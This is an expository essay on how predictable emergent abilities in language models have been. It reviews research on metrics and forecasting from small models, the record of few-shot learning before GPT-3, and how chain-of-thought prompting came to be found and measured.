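People often need the whole answer to be right. One wrong digit makes an invoice wrong, and one wrong symbol can stop a program from running. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2,724 when the correct sum is 9,724, an error of one token that makes the answer wrong by 7,000.

Forecasters could predict a smooth metric such as per-token accuracy and then convert it to an exact-match score, as defenders of smooth metrics might suggest, but the conversion magnifies small errors. A per-token accuracy of 0.95 gives an exact-match score of about 60% on a ten-token answer. A forecaster who could say only that per-token accuracy would lie between 0.90 and 0.97 would have to allow for an exact-match score anywhere from 35% to 74%.

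Hindsight is the more serious problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo chose their metrics in 2023, knowing which tasks had jumped, and drew curves that already included the 175-billion-parameter model. They predicted how a change of metric would alter those curves, not how an untested model would score. Their work is good evidence that a forecaster in 2020 could have seen progress in the smaller versions of GPT-3 by counting correct digits. It does not show that anyone did this, so GPT-3's arithmetic may have been foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it.

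### Predicting the exact score from smaller models

Other researchers have since tried to forecast the scores themselves. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models attempt the same question up to 100,000 times, until an answer passed. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated chance of success is 1 in 20,000. Even a model that would score zero on an ordinary test can have a measurable success rate, and the rates of several small models form a trend.

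They derived the shape of that trend from the scaling law for loss. If P is the success rate and N the number of parameters, then

P = exp(−c × N^−α)

where c and α are positive constants for the task. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

log(−log P) = log c − α × log N

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's results. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. This is their best-known prediction, but others were less accurate. For models trained on a different mixture of text, their predictions were too high by about 3% in relative terms on HumanEval and 19% on a test of guessing films from emoji. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so they did not extrapolate far.

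Hu and colleagues' method failed on the kind of ability that most impressed people in GPT-3, learning from examples in the prompt. They gave the models eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, which a model can solve only by learning from such examples. On five of these tasks, success grew faster with model size than the straight line predicted. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge. Hu and colleagues could fit a different curve to these tasks afterwards, but they said they were still a long way from predicting them.

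Multiple-choice scoring can also weaken the measured link between computing power and performance. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed the computing power used in training. They first used the probability that a model gave to the correct answer among all possible continuations of the text. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they measured the probability relative to the other listed options, the share fell to about 40%. Scoring answers simply as right or wrong lowered it further.

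Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability a larger model will give each wrong option, and researchers have found that these probabilities can vary by many orders of magnitude.

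Schaeffer used the Brier score in 2023 to remove the jumps from LaMDA's performance charts, but the score hardly made individual results easier to predict.

Later methods have extended the range of what small models can forecast:

- **Extra training.** *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to bring an ability forward. Training a weak model further on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and varying the amount of extra training shows how a stronger model will do without any.
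- **Direct curves.** In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), researchers predicted accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times more training computation, with an average error below 3 percentage points. They fitted the curves only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance.
- **Learned curves.** *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the records of other models how scores develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard curve. Some of those tasks improve steadily with size, while others level off or get worse.

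None of these curves helps much if every available model scores zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) deals with that case by making the test easier. The researchers showed models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden, and varied how much they revealed. Models that had scored close to zero then got some answers right, and accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint. A bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model, so the researchers could fit one formula to both and use it to predict what a larger model would score with no hint.

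Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast how a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation would score on school mathematics problems. In one version of their method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced a weaker model's choice of each word. Their forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, their method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

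These were backtests, since the large models already existed. The main comparison also left out cases in which every model scored zero, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never arrives. The results depended on averaging several training runs at each model size. With only one run per size, the average error in that mathematics test rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a flat line at zero can contain usable information. The method needs a test with worked solutions, so someone must already have thought of the ability and written the questions.

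### Jumps that a smooth metric does not remove

Some abilities still appear abruptly under continuous measures. Wei and colleagues saw jumps under partial-credit scoring on tasks such as naming chemical elements and translating French into English. The translation example is doubtful because it relies on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that BLEU changes sharply when a model's error rate changes slightly.

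Better evidence comes from a 2024 study by Du and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues summarise. The jumps persisted when the study measured the probability that models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters gave to correct answers on MMLU. Whatever the model's size, scores stayed close to random until its loss fell below a certain level, after which the scores rose. That suggests forecasters could use loss to predict when an ability will appear. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that other researchers have found models with the same loss and very different abilities.

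Sun and Wang, by contrast, found no sharp transition in the scores of 1,186 public models on six benchmarks, or in those of 4,569 on six harder ones. But their curves average over many developers' methods, so individual models could have jumped in score at different sizes without leaving a visible step in the average.

Chance in training may explain how both findings can be true. Developers start each model from random weights and usually train a large model only once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small models that differed only in this random start and tested them on sums longer than those in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. A chart with one model per size shows a jump if the models happen to switch from one group to the other, and a gentle slope if they all come from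 the same group.

The probability of ending up in the successful group rose smoothly with model size. The split between the groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, so scoring thresholds did not cause it. A forecaster might correctly say that a model of some size has a 70% chance of learning a skill, but a developer who trains one such model will still see it either succeed or fail.

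*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when skills appear during training. It uses Pythia, a family of public models with copies saved throughout training, and covers ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. The timing varied from run to run, and larger models learned earlier on average.

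The model's probability for the right next digit stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Over the same interval, several attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier words to use, switched from drawing on almost all of the input to drawing on the relevant digits. Copying those patterns into the earlier version of the model recovered most of the missing performance, so a real change inside the network caused the jump. But the researchers studied small models on single prompts, and the jumps happened during training, not between a small finished model and a large one.

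Even a sudden internal change can follow a rule. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when a model forms induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it, which helps the model to learn from its prompt. If U is the number of training updates before they form, B the number of text passages per update and C the length of each passage, then

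U = e^13.54 × B^−0.47 × C^−0.59

Doubling the length of the passages cuts the wait before induction heads form by about a third, and doubling the number of passages cuts it by a little over a quarter. The formula fits the measurements closely, but the researchers obtained it only after watching induction heads form.

### One ability behind many

The long list of emergent abilities may overstate how many separate surprises there were. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) ran over 1,000 experiments and concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four families of models on 22 tasks and found that, without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing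 on all but two tasks. One of those two relied on remembered facts and the other on grammar.

Berti and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to newer systems, and reasoning models have since gone far beyond the ones Lu and colleagues tested. Lu and colleagues' warning against overestimating what models can do has held up poorly, but their explanation of the early jumps can be right even if later models reason well. If it is right, forecasters had less to predict, because someone who correctly predicted when models would learn from examples would also have predicted much of the list.

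The explanation does not account for in-context learning itself, which is also the ability that Hu and colleagues' forecasts got wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues likewise found to help only large models, originally relied on in-context learning because the prompt included worked examples.

### Which surprises dissolve

The sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic mostly disappears under a better metric, as do LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks and many of the zero scores that made small models look incapable. In these cases the models were already improving, but researchers used tests that could not detect it. They could have reduced the surprise by counting correct digits or using a longer test.

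Three kinds of surprise remain. First, the exact score on a multiple-choice test is hard to predict even with a smooth metric, because it also depends on the wrong answer options. Second, when a particular training run acquires a skill depends partly on chance, so the best possible forecast is a probability. Third, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, finds that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and leaves open which of the rest reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

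The largest remaining source of surprise is abilities that nobody has tested for. Every method here begins with a task someone chose to measure, so a smoother metric cannot reveal an ability that has no test. Whether GPT-3's few-shot learning was this kind of surprise depends on whether anyone had already tested smaller models for it.

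## In-context and few-shot learning: the record before GPT-3

OpenAI had already tested few-shot learning in a smaller model, GPT-2. Fifteen months before GPT-3 came out, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that GPT-2 could translate some French and answer a few trivia questions after reading examples in its prompt. The scores were low and the researchers called the tests "zero-shot", so few readers seem to have noticed that the model was using examples. The idea that a neural network can learn a new task without changing its weights was almost twenty years old by then.

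### Networks that learn to learn

Researchers call this idea meta-learning, or learning to learn. In ordinary training, a network sees many examples of one task, and an algorithm adjusts its weights until it performs the task well. In meta-learning, the network trains on many small tasks. A researcher might pick five unfamiliar letters, give each a number at random, and show the network one or two labelled drawings of each. The researcher then shows it a new drawing of one of the five letters and has it predict the number. The algorithm adjusts the weights according to the answer, and the researcher starts again with five other letters.

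Because the numbers change every time, the network can't succeed by memorising which letter has which number, so it has to use the examples it has just read. After enough rounds, the researcher can freeze the weights and the network will still handle letters it has never seen. Its weights changed slowly over many tasks, but it learns each new task quickly in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads.

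In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's researchers listed earlier work that resembled their method. The oldest example was a 2001 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues, whose network adapted to a task through its activations while its weights stayed fixed.

Interest in the approach grew around 2016, when Adam Santoro and colleagues built a network with an external memory that it could write to and read from. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), they gave the network labelled examples before testing it on new ones, and arranged the input so that it could not simply copy a label into its answer. *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017) notes that the network learned to recognise handwritten characters from a single example of each. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) mostly studied images, but it also created a one-shot task from English text,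 using the Penn Treebank.

Other researchers applied meta-learning to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. OpenAI's researchers thought one such method, RL² from 2016, was the closest in structure to putting examples in GPT-3's prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3, Gwern Branwen quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team had been surprised when meta-learning appeared in networks of several designs. Botvinick said that if a system has memory and trains by reinforcement on a series of related tasks, meta-learning is "something that just happens". Branwen doesn't date the remark, so it can't count as a forecast, but the experiments Botvinick described came before GPT-3.

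Researchers therefore knew that networks trained on a series of small tasks could learn in context, but they had not shown that a network trained only to predict ordinary text would do the same.

### How ordinary text came to look like a set of tasks

In *The Natural Language Decathlon* (June 2018), McCann, Keskar and colleagues trained one network on ten language tasks, including translation, summarising and judging whether a review is positive. They stated every task in words, as people now do in a prompt, by writing it as a question about a passage of text, so the network needed no special parts for any of them. The network also showed some zero-shot ability to classify text.

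Radford and colleagues built on this work when they designed GPT-2. They reasoned that in meta-learning each task counts as a single training example. Machine learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, but the two most ambitious projects until then had combined only 10 and 17 tasks. Writing enough tasks by hand looked hopeless, so they turned to the web, where people demonstrate tasks without meaning to, for instance by quoting a French phrase and then giving its English meaning.

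Radford and colleagues also argued, much as Henighan and colleagues did a year later, that a model that predicted text perfectly would be able to do tasks such as translation. A translation exercise written out as text ends with the translation, so the model would have to translate perfectly to predict the whole text. They recognised that real training might not come close to perfect prediction. In simplified experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than models trained on the tasks directly.

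They then made a prediction, which they called speculation, that a language model with enough capacity "will begin to learn to infer and perform the tasks" that people demonstrate in text, because doing so helps it to predict the text. This is an ability forecast. It identifies a behaviour that larger models should show, but gives no size, date or level of skill.

Radford and colleagues credited an earlier hint to a 2018 study by Liu and others, who had trained a model to write Wikipedia articles and noticed that it had also learned to translate names between languages.

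### What GPT-2 did with examples in its prompt

OpenAI trained four models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web pages and named the largest GPT-2. The researchers tested it on tasks they had not trained it for, and in two of the tests they put examples in the prompt.

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on translation by giving it several example pairs, each written as an English sentence, an equals sign and the French version, followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. They took the model's continuation as its translation. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. This was slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system trained without translated examples. Radford and colleagues were surprised that it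 could translate at all, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training text. A later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text.

OpenAI tested GPT-2's general knowledge by showing it some questions with short answers and then asking a new one. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. Systems that could look up documents managed 30 to 50%. But GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest of the four models tested, which did no better than always giving the most common answer for each type of question.

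Other tests used no examples. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four systems trained on over 127,000 answers. It also summarised news articles when the researchers added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", but its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random. Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's performance on such tasks was "still far from use-able".

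OpenAI's researchers reported GPT-2's results on these tasks as zero-shot because they had not trained the model on any of them. Under the definitions OpenAI adopted a year later, the translation and trivia tests were few-shot. A footnote in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" explains that the earlier label was ambiguous because the method often involved giving the model examples.

A forecaster in 2019 could have extended these results to a larger model. Radford and colleagues wrote that performance rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of a model's size. On Natural Questions, a 13-fold increase in size had raised the score from about 0.8% to 4.1%. Extended to 175 billion parameters, a straight line gives about 10%. Multiplying the score by 5.3 for each 13-fold increase instead gives about 87%. GPT-3 scored 14.6% without examples and 29.9% with them. It was also trained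 on more text and for longer, so size was not the only difference. The published scores gave good reason to expect a large improvement, but not enough information to predict its size.

### What people forecast between GPT-2 and GPT-3

On 21 March 2019, about five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a user of an online forum guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020, with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, trained on 400 gigabytes of text plus pictures. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and its largest source of text was 570 gigabytes after filtering. The parameter guess is the more impressive success, because even the lower end of its range was 67 times the size of GPT-2.

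The same list contained clear misses. The user expected the model to turn text into pictures and pictures into text, which GPT-3 could not do, and thought the public would not hear of it until 2021. After GPT-3 came out, the user marked each guess right or wrong. Another forum member replied that OpenAI had also been working on a model that used images, and that the user had wrongly assumed this project and GPT-3 would be the same.

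This forecast gave a date for a model but no probabilities. The only language ability it named was translation, at 70% of human performance. A reader who believed it would have expected a very large model in 2020, but would not have known about GPT-3's best-known ability, learning from examples, which the forecast did not mention.

Some people who did expect that ability kept quiet. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised new papers for a newsletter, wrote after GPT-3's release that he had long heard people "quietly hypothesizing" that ordinary training on diverse enough tasks could produce general reasoning, which would let a model adapt quickly to new ones. He called GPT-3 a powerful demonstration of this. His remark is good evidence that the idea was circulating, but he did not name the people or say how confident they had been. They had not published their expectations, so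 nobody else could have acted on them.

Before GPT-3, most researchers were probably not asking what a language model could learn from ten examples in a prompt. In 2019, they usually fine-tuned language models, which means training them further on thousands of examples of a task. Developers had built larger models by early 2020, up to 17 billion parameters, but someone who planned to fine-tune a model had little reason to study what it could learn from a prompt.

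### What OpenAI set out to test

In May 2020, OpenAI's researchers wrote in the introduction to "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" that GPT-2 had shown some promise at learning from its prompt but performed far worse than fine-tuned models. Because loss kept falling smoothly as models grew, they thought it "plausible" that in-context learning would improve strongly too, and they said they had trained GPT-3 to test this hypothesis. Their account is hard to reconcile with a widely read 2021 survey of large AI models, which described GPT-3's in-context learning as not "anticipated to arise".

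"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, tested eight models on the same tasks with only an instruction, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the model's input, usually 10 to 100. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rose steadily with model size, and scores with several examples rose faster. Larger models were therefore better both at the tasks and at using examples.

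LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be a single word that ends it, so a model may give a sensible continuation that counts as wrong. The researchers therefore rewrote the test as fill-in-the-blank questions and showed the model several solved ones. Compared with using no examples, this lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%.

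Several examples also raised GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, another set of general-knowledge questions, from 14.4% to 41.5%. A fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 37.4%. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, examples raised GPT-3's score from 64.3% to 71.2%, a record for systems that could not look anything up. Even with examples, GPT-3 did badly on some tests of logic and reading comprehension.

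OpenAI's researchers left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or only recognised tasks it had seen in training. If it mainly recognised them, forecasters needed to predict, in part, how much a large model would absorb from its training text, which is a less surprising ability than learning something new in a few seconds.

### How readers reacted

In late May 2020, nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger and enthusiastic user of GPT-2, published one of the first detailed reviews, a hostile post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The blogger called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and said everyone already knew that bigger models did better. In the blogger's view, GPT-2 had arguably been the real advance.

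The review also questioned whether GPT-3 was learning much from its examples. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, one example helped, but more examples brought little improvement. For arithmetic, OpenAI had given the model 50 solved sums, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could reveal about addition that the first 49 had not. Shah likewise wondered why one example was not enough, though he noted that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score.

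In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a different reading, writing that OpenAI had predicted in the GPT-2 paper that larger versions would become more capable and more general, and had now confirmed it. This somewhat overstates the paper's claim, because Radford and colleagues speculated about models with enough capacity without specifying a level against which GPT-3 could be tested.

Another commenter, dxu, asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters, arguing that without a clear prediction, calling the paper unsurprising was just hindsight bias. Nostalgebraist answered that simple extrapolation would have suggested better language modelling, similar gains on specific tasks with or without examples, and a continuing large advantage for fine-tuning. All three predictions were broadly right, but they contained no numbers, and nostalgebraist had not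 published them before GPT-3. Dxu called them trivial.

Even with the results in front of them, the two disagreed about what would happen next. The commenter listed eight tasks on which scores seemed to jump at the larger sizes, and suspected that scores on other tasks would jump later. The blogger saw mostly noise, and thought that on several tasks GPT-3 would probably never catch up with fine-tuned models. One was Word in Context, a test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Someone later closed half the gap on that test just by writing a better prompt.

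In the same exchange, nostalgebraist predicted that people would always prefer fine-tuning to examples in a prompt as a practical tool. The blogger was a knowledgeable critic who had seen OpenAI's published scores and still doubted that few-shot learning would be useful. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist admitted to having been "blindsided" when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through written prompts, and withdrew the remark that the paper was about the least interesting of its kind imaginable in 2020. Today, most people who use language models do so through prompts and never fine-tune one.

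Branwen was much more impressed, but he was surprised too. His newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) lists his essay on GPT-3, which he kept revising for months. In "The Scaling Hypothesis" he wrote that he had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters. He had also suspected, from the results of other large models, that the gains from scale were starting to shrink. He credited OpenAI with forecasting that the gains would continue, but called the meta-learning "unpredicted". He knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that it would happen where it did.

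Another statement in the essay seems to contradict this. Looking back over ten years of progress, Branwen wrote that it had all been "unsurprising and easily predicted" for anyone who listened to the right people, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever. The two statements are consistent if this one is only about the general trend. Moravec had forecast when computing power would become cheap enough, and Sutskever had argued that large networks would work if people dared to build them, but neither view was a forecast that a text predictor would learn from examples.

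### Grading the record

The answer to whether anyone foresaw few-shot learning depends on which part of GPT-3's success is meant.

| What happened | Best public record before May 2020 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A language model used examples in its prompt | GPT-2's translation and trivia tests, reported by Radford and colleagues in 2019 | Unread finding |
| It did so well enough to be useful | The 2019 speculation that models with enough capacity would infer and perform tasks, with no level given | Genuine surprise to most people |
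| It did so at 175 billion parameters | The March 2019 forecast of the model's size and year, which left out the ability | Unforeseen, though the threshold depends on the definition |

The GPT-2 paper was famous, but people remembered it for the model's fluent writing and zero-shot results and overlooked this finding. Even nostalgebraist, who knew GPT-2 well, wrote that OpenAI had used no examples in its prompts, which was true of the summaries but not of the translations or the trivia questions. Branwen similarly contrasted GPT-2, which had learned common language tasks, with GPT-3, which had learned to pick up new tasks from examples. GPT-3 was better at this, but GPT-2 already had a weak form of the ability. Calling in-context learning new in 2020 is therefore hindsight inflation, though probably innocent.

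The strongest evidence that GPT-3 was a surprise is how good it was. Nobody had published a forecast of the score a model would reach from examples alone, and the available results were compatible with anything from a modest gain to near-perfect answers. Informed readers disagreed about whether the ability was useful even after seeing the scores. But nobody seems to have recorded a probability beforehand, so there is no way to calculate how surprised anyone should have been. Most of the evidence is people describing their surprise afterwards, and Branwen had an interest in portraying GPT-3 as a turning point.

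The size at which few-shot learning appeared depends partly on how it is defined. OpenAI reported fairly smooth gains across its eight models, with no single size at which the ability suddenly emerged. If few-shot learning means any benefit from examples, models well below 175 billion parameters had it. On LAMBADA, the version with 2.7 billion parameters, given examples, beat the previous record, which a model six times its size had set. GPT-3 did not have the ability if it means beating fine-tuned systems on most tasks. Nobody in this record predicted in 2018 that few-shot learning would follow at about ten times GPT-2's size, as Branwen's 2021 challenge required. But a forecaster would first have had to define few-shot learning, and whether a model of that size had it would have depended on the task.

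Before GPT-3, most meta-learning researchers were building special networks and training them on purpose-made tasks. Radford and colleagues were unusual in thinking that web pages could do the same job as those tasks, and they were not sure that it would work. In hindsight, the 2001 and 2016 learning-to-learn experiments, the ten tasks of McCann and colleagues and the speculation about GPT-2 can look like steps towards GPT-3, which makes its few-shot learning seem more obvious than it was.

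### Should private expectations at OpenAI count?

The public record may be the wrong place to look for foresight. The people best placed to predict GPT-3 worked at OpenAI, and a company has good reasons not to publish what it expects from its next product. OpenAI spent heavily on the model, which suggests that its staff expected something good.

The GPT-3 paper contains some evidence of what OpenAI's researchers expected. Its list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with having "initially predicted" that a giant language model would show continued gains, and Alec Radford with having first demonstrated few-shot learning in language models. The researchers also thanked Paul Christiano in the acknowledgements for early discussions of scaling, which lends some support to his claim in 2021 that GPT-3 had fitted his expectations.

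But the list credits nobody with predicting strong few-shot learning. It credits Kaplan and McCandlish with forecasting a trend, and Radford with a finding. An employee who had clearly forecast the ability would very likely have been mentioned, since the list was meant to share out credit. The word "plausible" in the introduction also fits a team that hoped for the result but wasn't sure of it, as does Dario Amodei's later recollection that in 2019 he had thought scaling "a 50/50 thing".

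OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3 shows that its leaders thought the idea had some chance of working, but not that they expected it to work. Branwen put the cost of training at about $5 million. If OpenAI thought that success would be worth $50 million, the model was a good bet at any chance of success above 10%.

OpenAI's researchers may have formed a better forecast during the project. They trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, and among these the larger models already gained more from examples in their prompts. If the researchers had those results before they finished the largest model, they could have estimated its scores fairly well and would have been much less surprised than anyone outside the company. But the GPT-3 paper contains no such forecast and does not give the order in which they trained the models.

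Private expectations should count in judging whether few-shot learning was foreseeable, provided that a document from the time records them. An internal memo from 2019 with expected scores would show that people with the right information could predict the ability, and it would weaken any later claim by the company that nobody could have known. It would not change what outsiders could have known. The public had GPT-2's results and speculation about larger models, and could have done more with both.

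## Chain-of-thought prompting: a finding that went unread

GPT-3's published scores understated what the model could do. It solved more arithmetic problems when the user had it write out the steps before the answer. People playing a computer game noticed this in July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced the model, but researchers did not measure the effect on standard tests until 2022.

### Sums in a fantasy game

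AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, continues a story from whatever the player types, so players could try the model without waiting for OpenAI to give them access. Gwern Branwen's page *NN Inner Monologue* traces the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to these players, some of them users of the anonymous message board 4chan, and to early users of OpenAI's own service. They saw GPT-3 fail at simple multiplication, as OpenAI's researchers had reported. When they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time, GPT-3 solved it. One of the characters was Holo, a wolf-girl from a Japanese animated series.

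Zachary Robertson posted a longer example on the forum LessWrong. He used AI Dungeon to ask GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers by recursion, dealing with one item and then applying the same procedure to the rest. The model explained one step badly but recovered after more prompting. Robertson then ran two copies, one to pick out the first number in the list and the other to keep a running total. Together they could add up a list, though they struggled with larger sums. He thought a patient person could reproduce this in an hour, but he had nearly given up several times while looking for prompts that worked.

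Researchers already knew that written steps help a system trained to produce them. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected 100,000 examples of algebra problems with answers and rationales, which explain the solution in small steps of words and formulas, and trained their system to write a rationale for each problem. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and it produced useful steps because a player had set up a scene that called for them.

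### From forum posts to published results

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell described the trick to an academic audience in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They credited Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who had shown GPT-3 checking possible answers one by one. In both cases a person had guided the model through the problem. Reynolds and McDonell thought such guidance was often unnecessary, because GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for working through problems, and a short phrase such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" could get it to use one. They tried this phrase on a small mathematical problem and a multiple-choice question about analogies, and printed GPT-3's responses but reported no scores.

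At the end of that year, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. This greatly improved their performance on tasks from long addition to predicting what a computer program would do. The models could also learn to do this from only a few examples in the prompt. Nye and colleagues introduced their result with the word "surprisingly", about 17 months after the players had found that GPT-3 did better when it worked step by step.

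The name "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which Wei, Wang and colleagues published in January 2022. Jason Wei, then at Google, also led the later paper on emergent abilities. His team wrote eight word problems with worked solutions and put them at the start of the prompt. For comparison, they also gave the models the same problems with only the final answers. The hardest test for the models was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that take several steps to solve.

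| Model | Parameters | Correct, answer only | Correct, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The researchers assumed the sizes of the GPT-3 models, since they used OpenAI's commercial versions. The score of 56.9% narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by fine-tuning GPT-3 on such problems and adding a second model to check its answers. Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference on problems that needed only one operation, where the largest GPT-3 model's score fell from 90.9% without it to 88.8% with it.

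Wei and colleagues concluded that gains appear only at around 100 billion parameters, and Branwen puts the threshold above 80 billion. The table does not quite support either figure, because PaLM's score tripled at 62 billion parameters.

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the model did not need worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked it for the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, this raised the score of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model's score also rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four names. The phrase did not help with commonsense questions.

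### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to begin its reply with the answer, it must solve the whole problem in that one pass. Reynolds and McDonell compared this to making a student answer without scratch paper. When the model first writes a step such as "he had 5 balls and bought 6 more", it reads those words as it produces later tokens, so it can use results it has already worked out.

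Branwen considers a problem with five steps, where one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 59% of such problems, because the chances multiply, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 95%. Writing out the steps helps because each step gets its own computation, which makes it easier and raises the 90% towards 99%. A model that skips the writing still has to get every step right, but without that help. Branwen guesses that, with ordinary prompts, a model might have to be more than ten times as large to improve as much.

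The same calculation may explain why small models gain nothing. If a model gets each step right only half the time, it solves about 3% of five-step problems even when it writes out every step. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps.

They also ran experiments to rule out other explanations, using the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K. Written steps had raised its score from 6.5% to 14.3%. When the model instead wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which allowed more computation but recorded no intermediate steps, it scored 6.4%. To test whether the worked examples merely reminded the model of relevant knowledge, they had it give the answer before the reasoning, and it scored 6.1%. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%. The gain therefore seems to depend on the model writing useful words before it answers.

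Branwen suggests that models did not write out steps unprompted, even though steps help so much, because people rarely show their work in the text that models learn to imitate. Web pages usually follow a question with only the answer, so a model trained to continue them does the same.

### How much a score depends on the prompt

An elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on an ordinary test and the score it could get with better elicitation. Wei and colleagues found a large one when they raised the largest GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 15.6% to 46.9% by changing only the prompt. They concluded that standard prompts give a lower bound on what a model can do.

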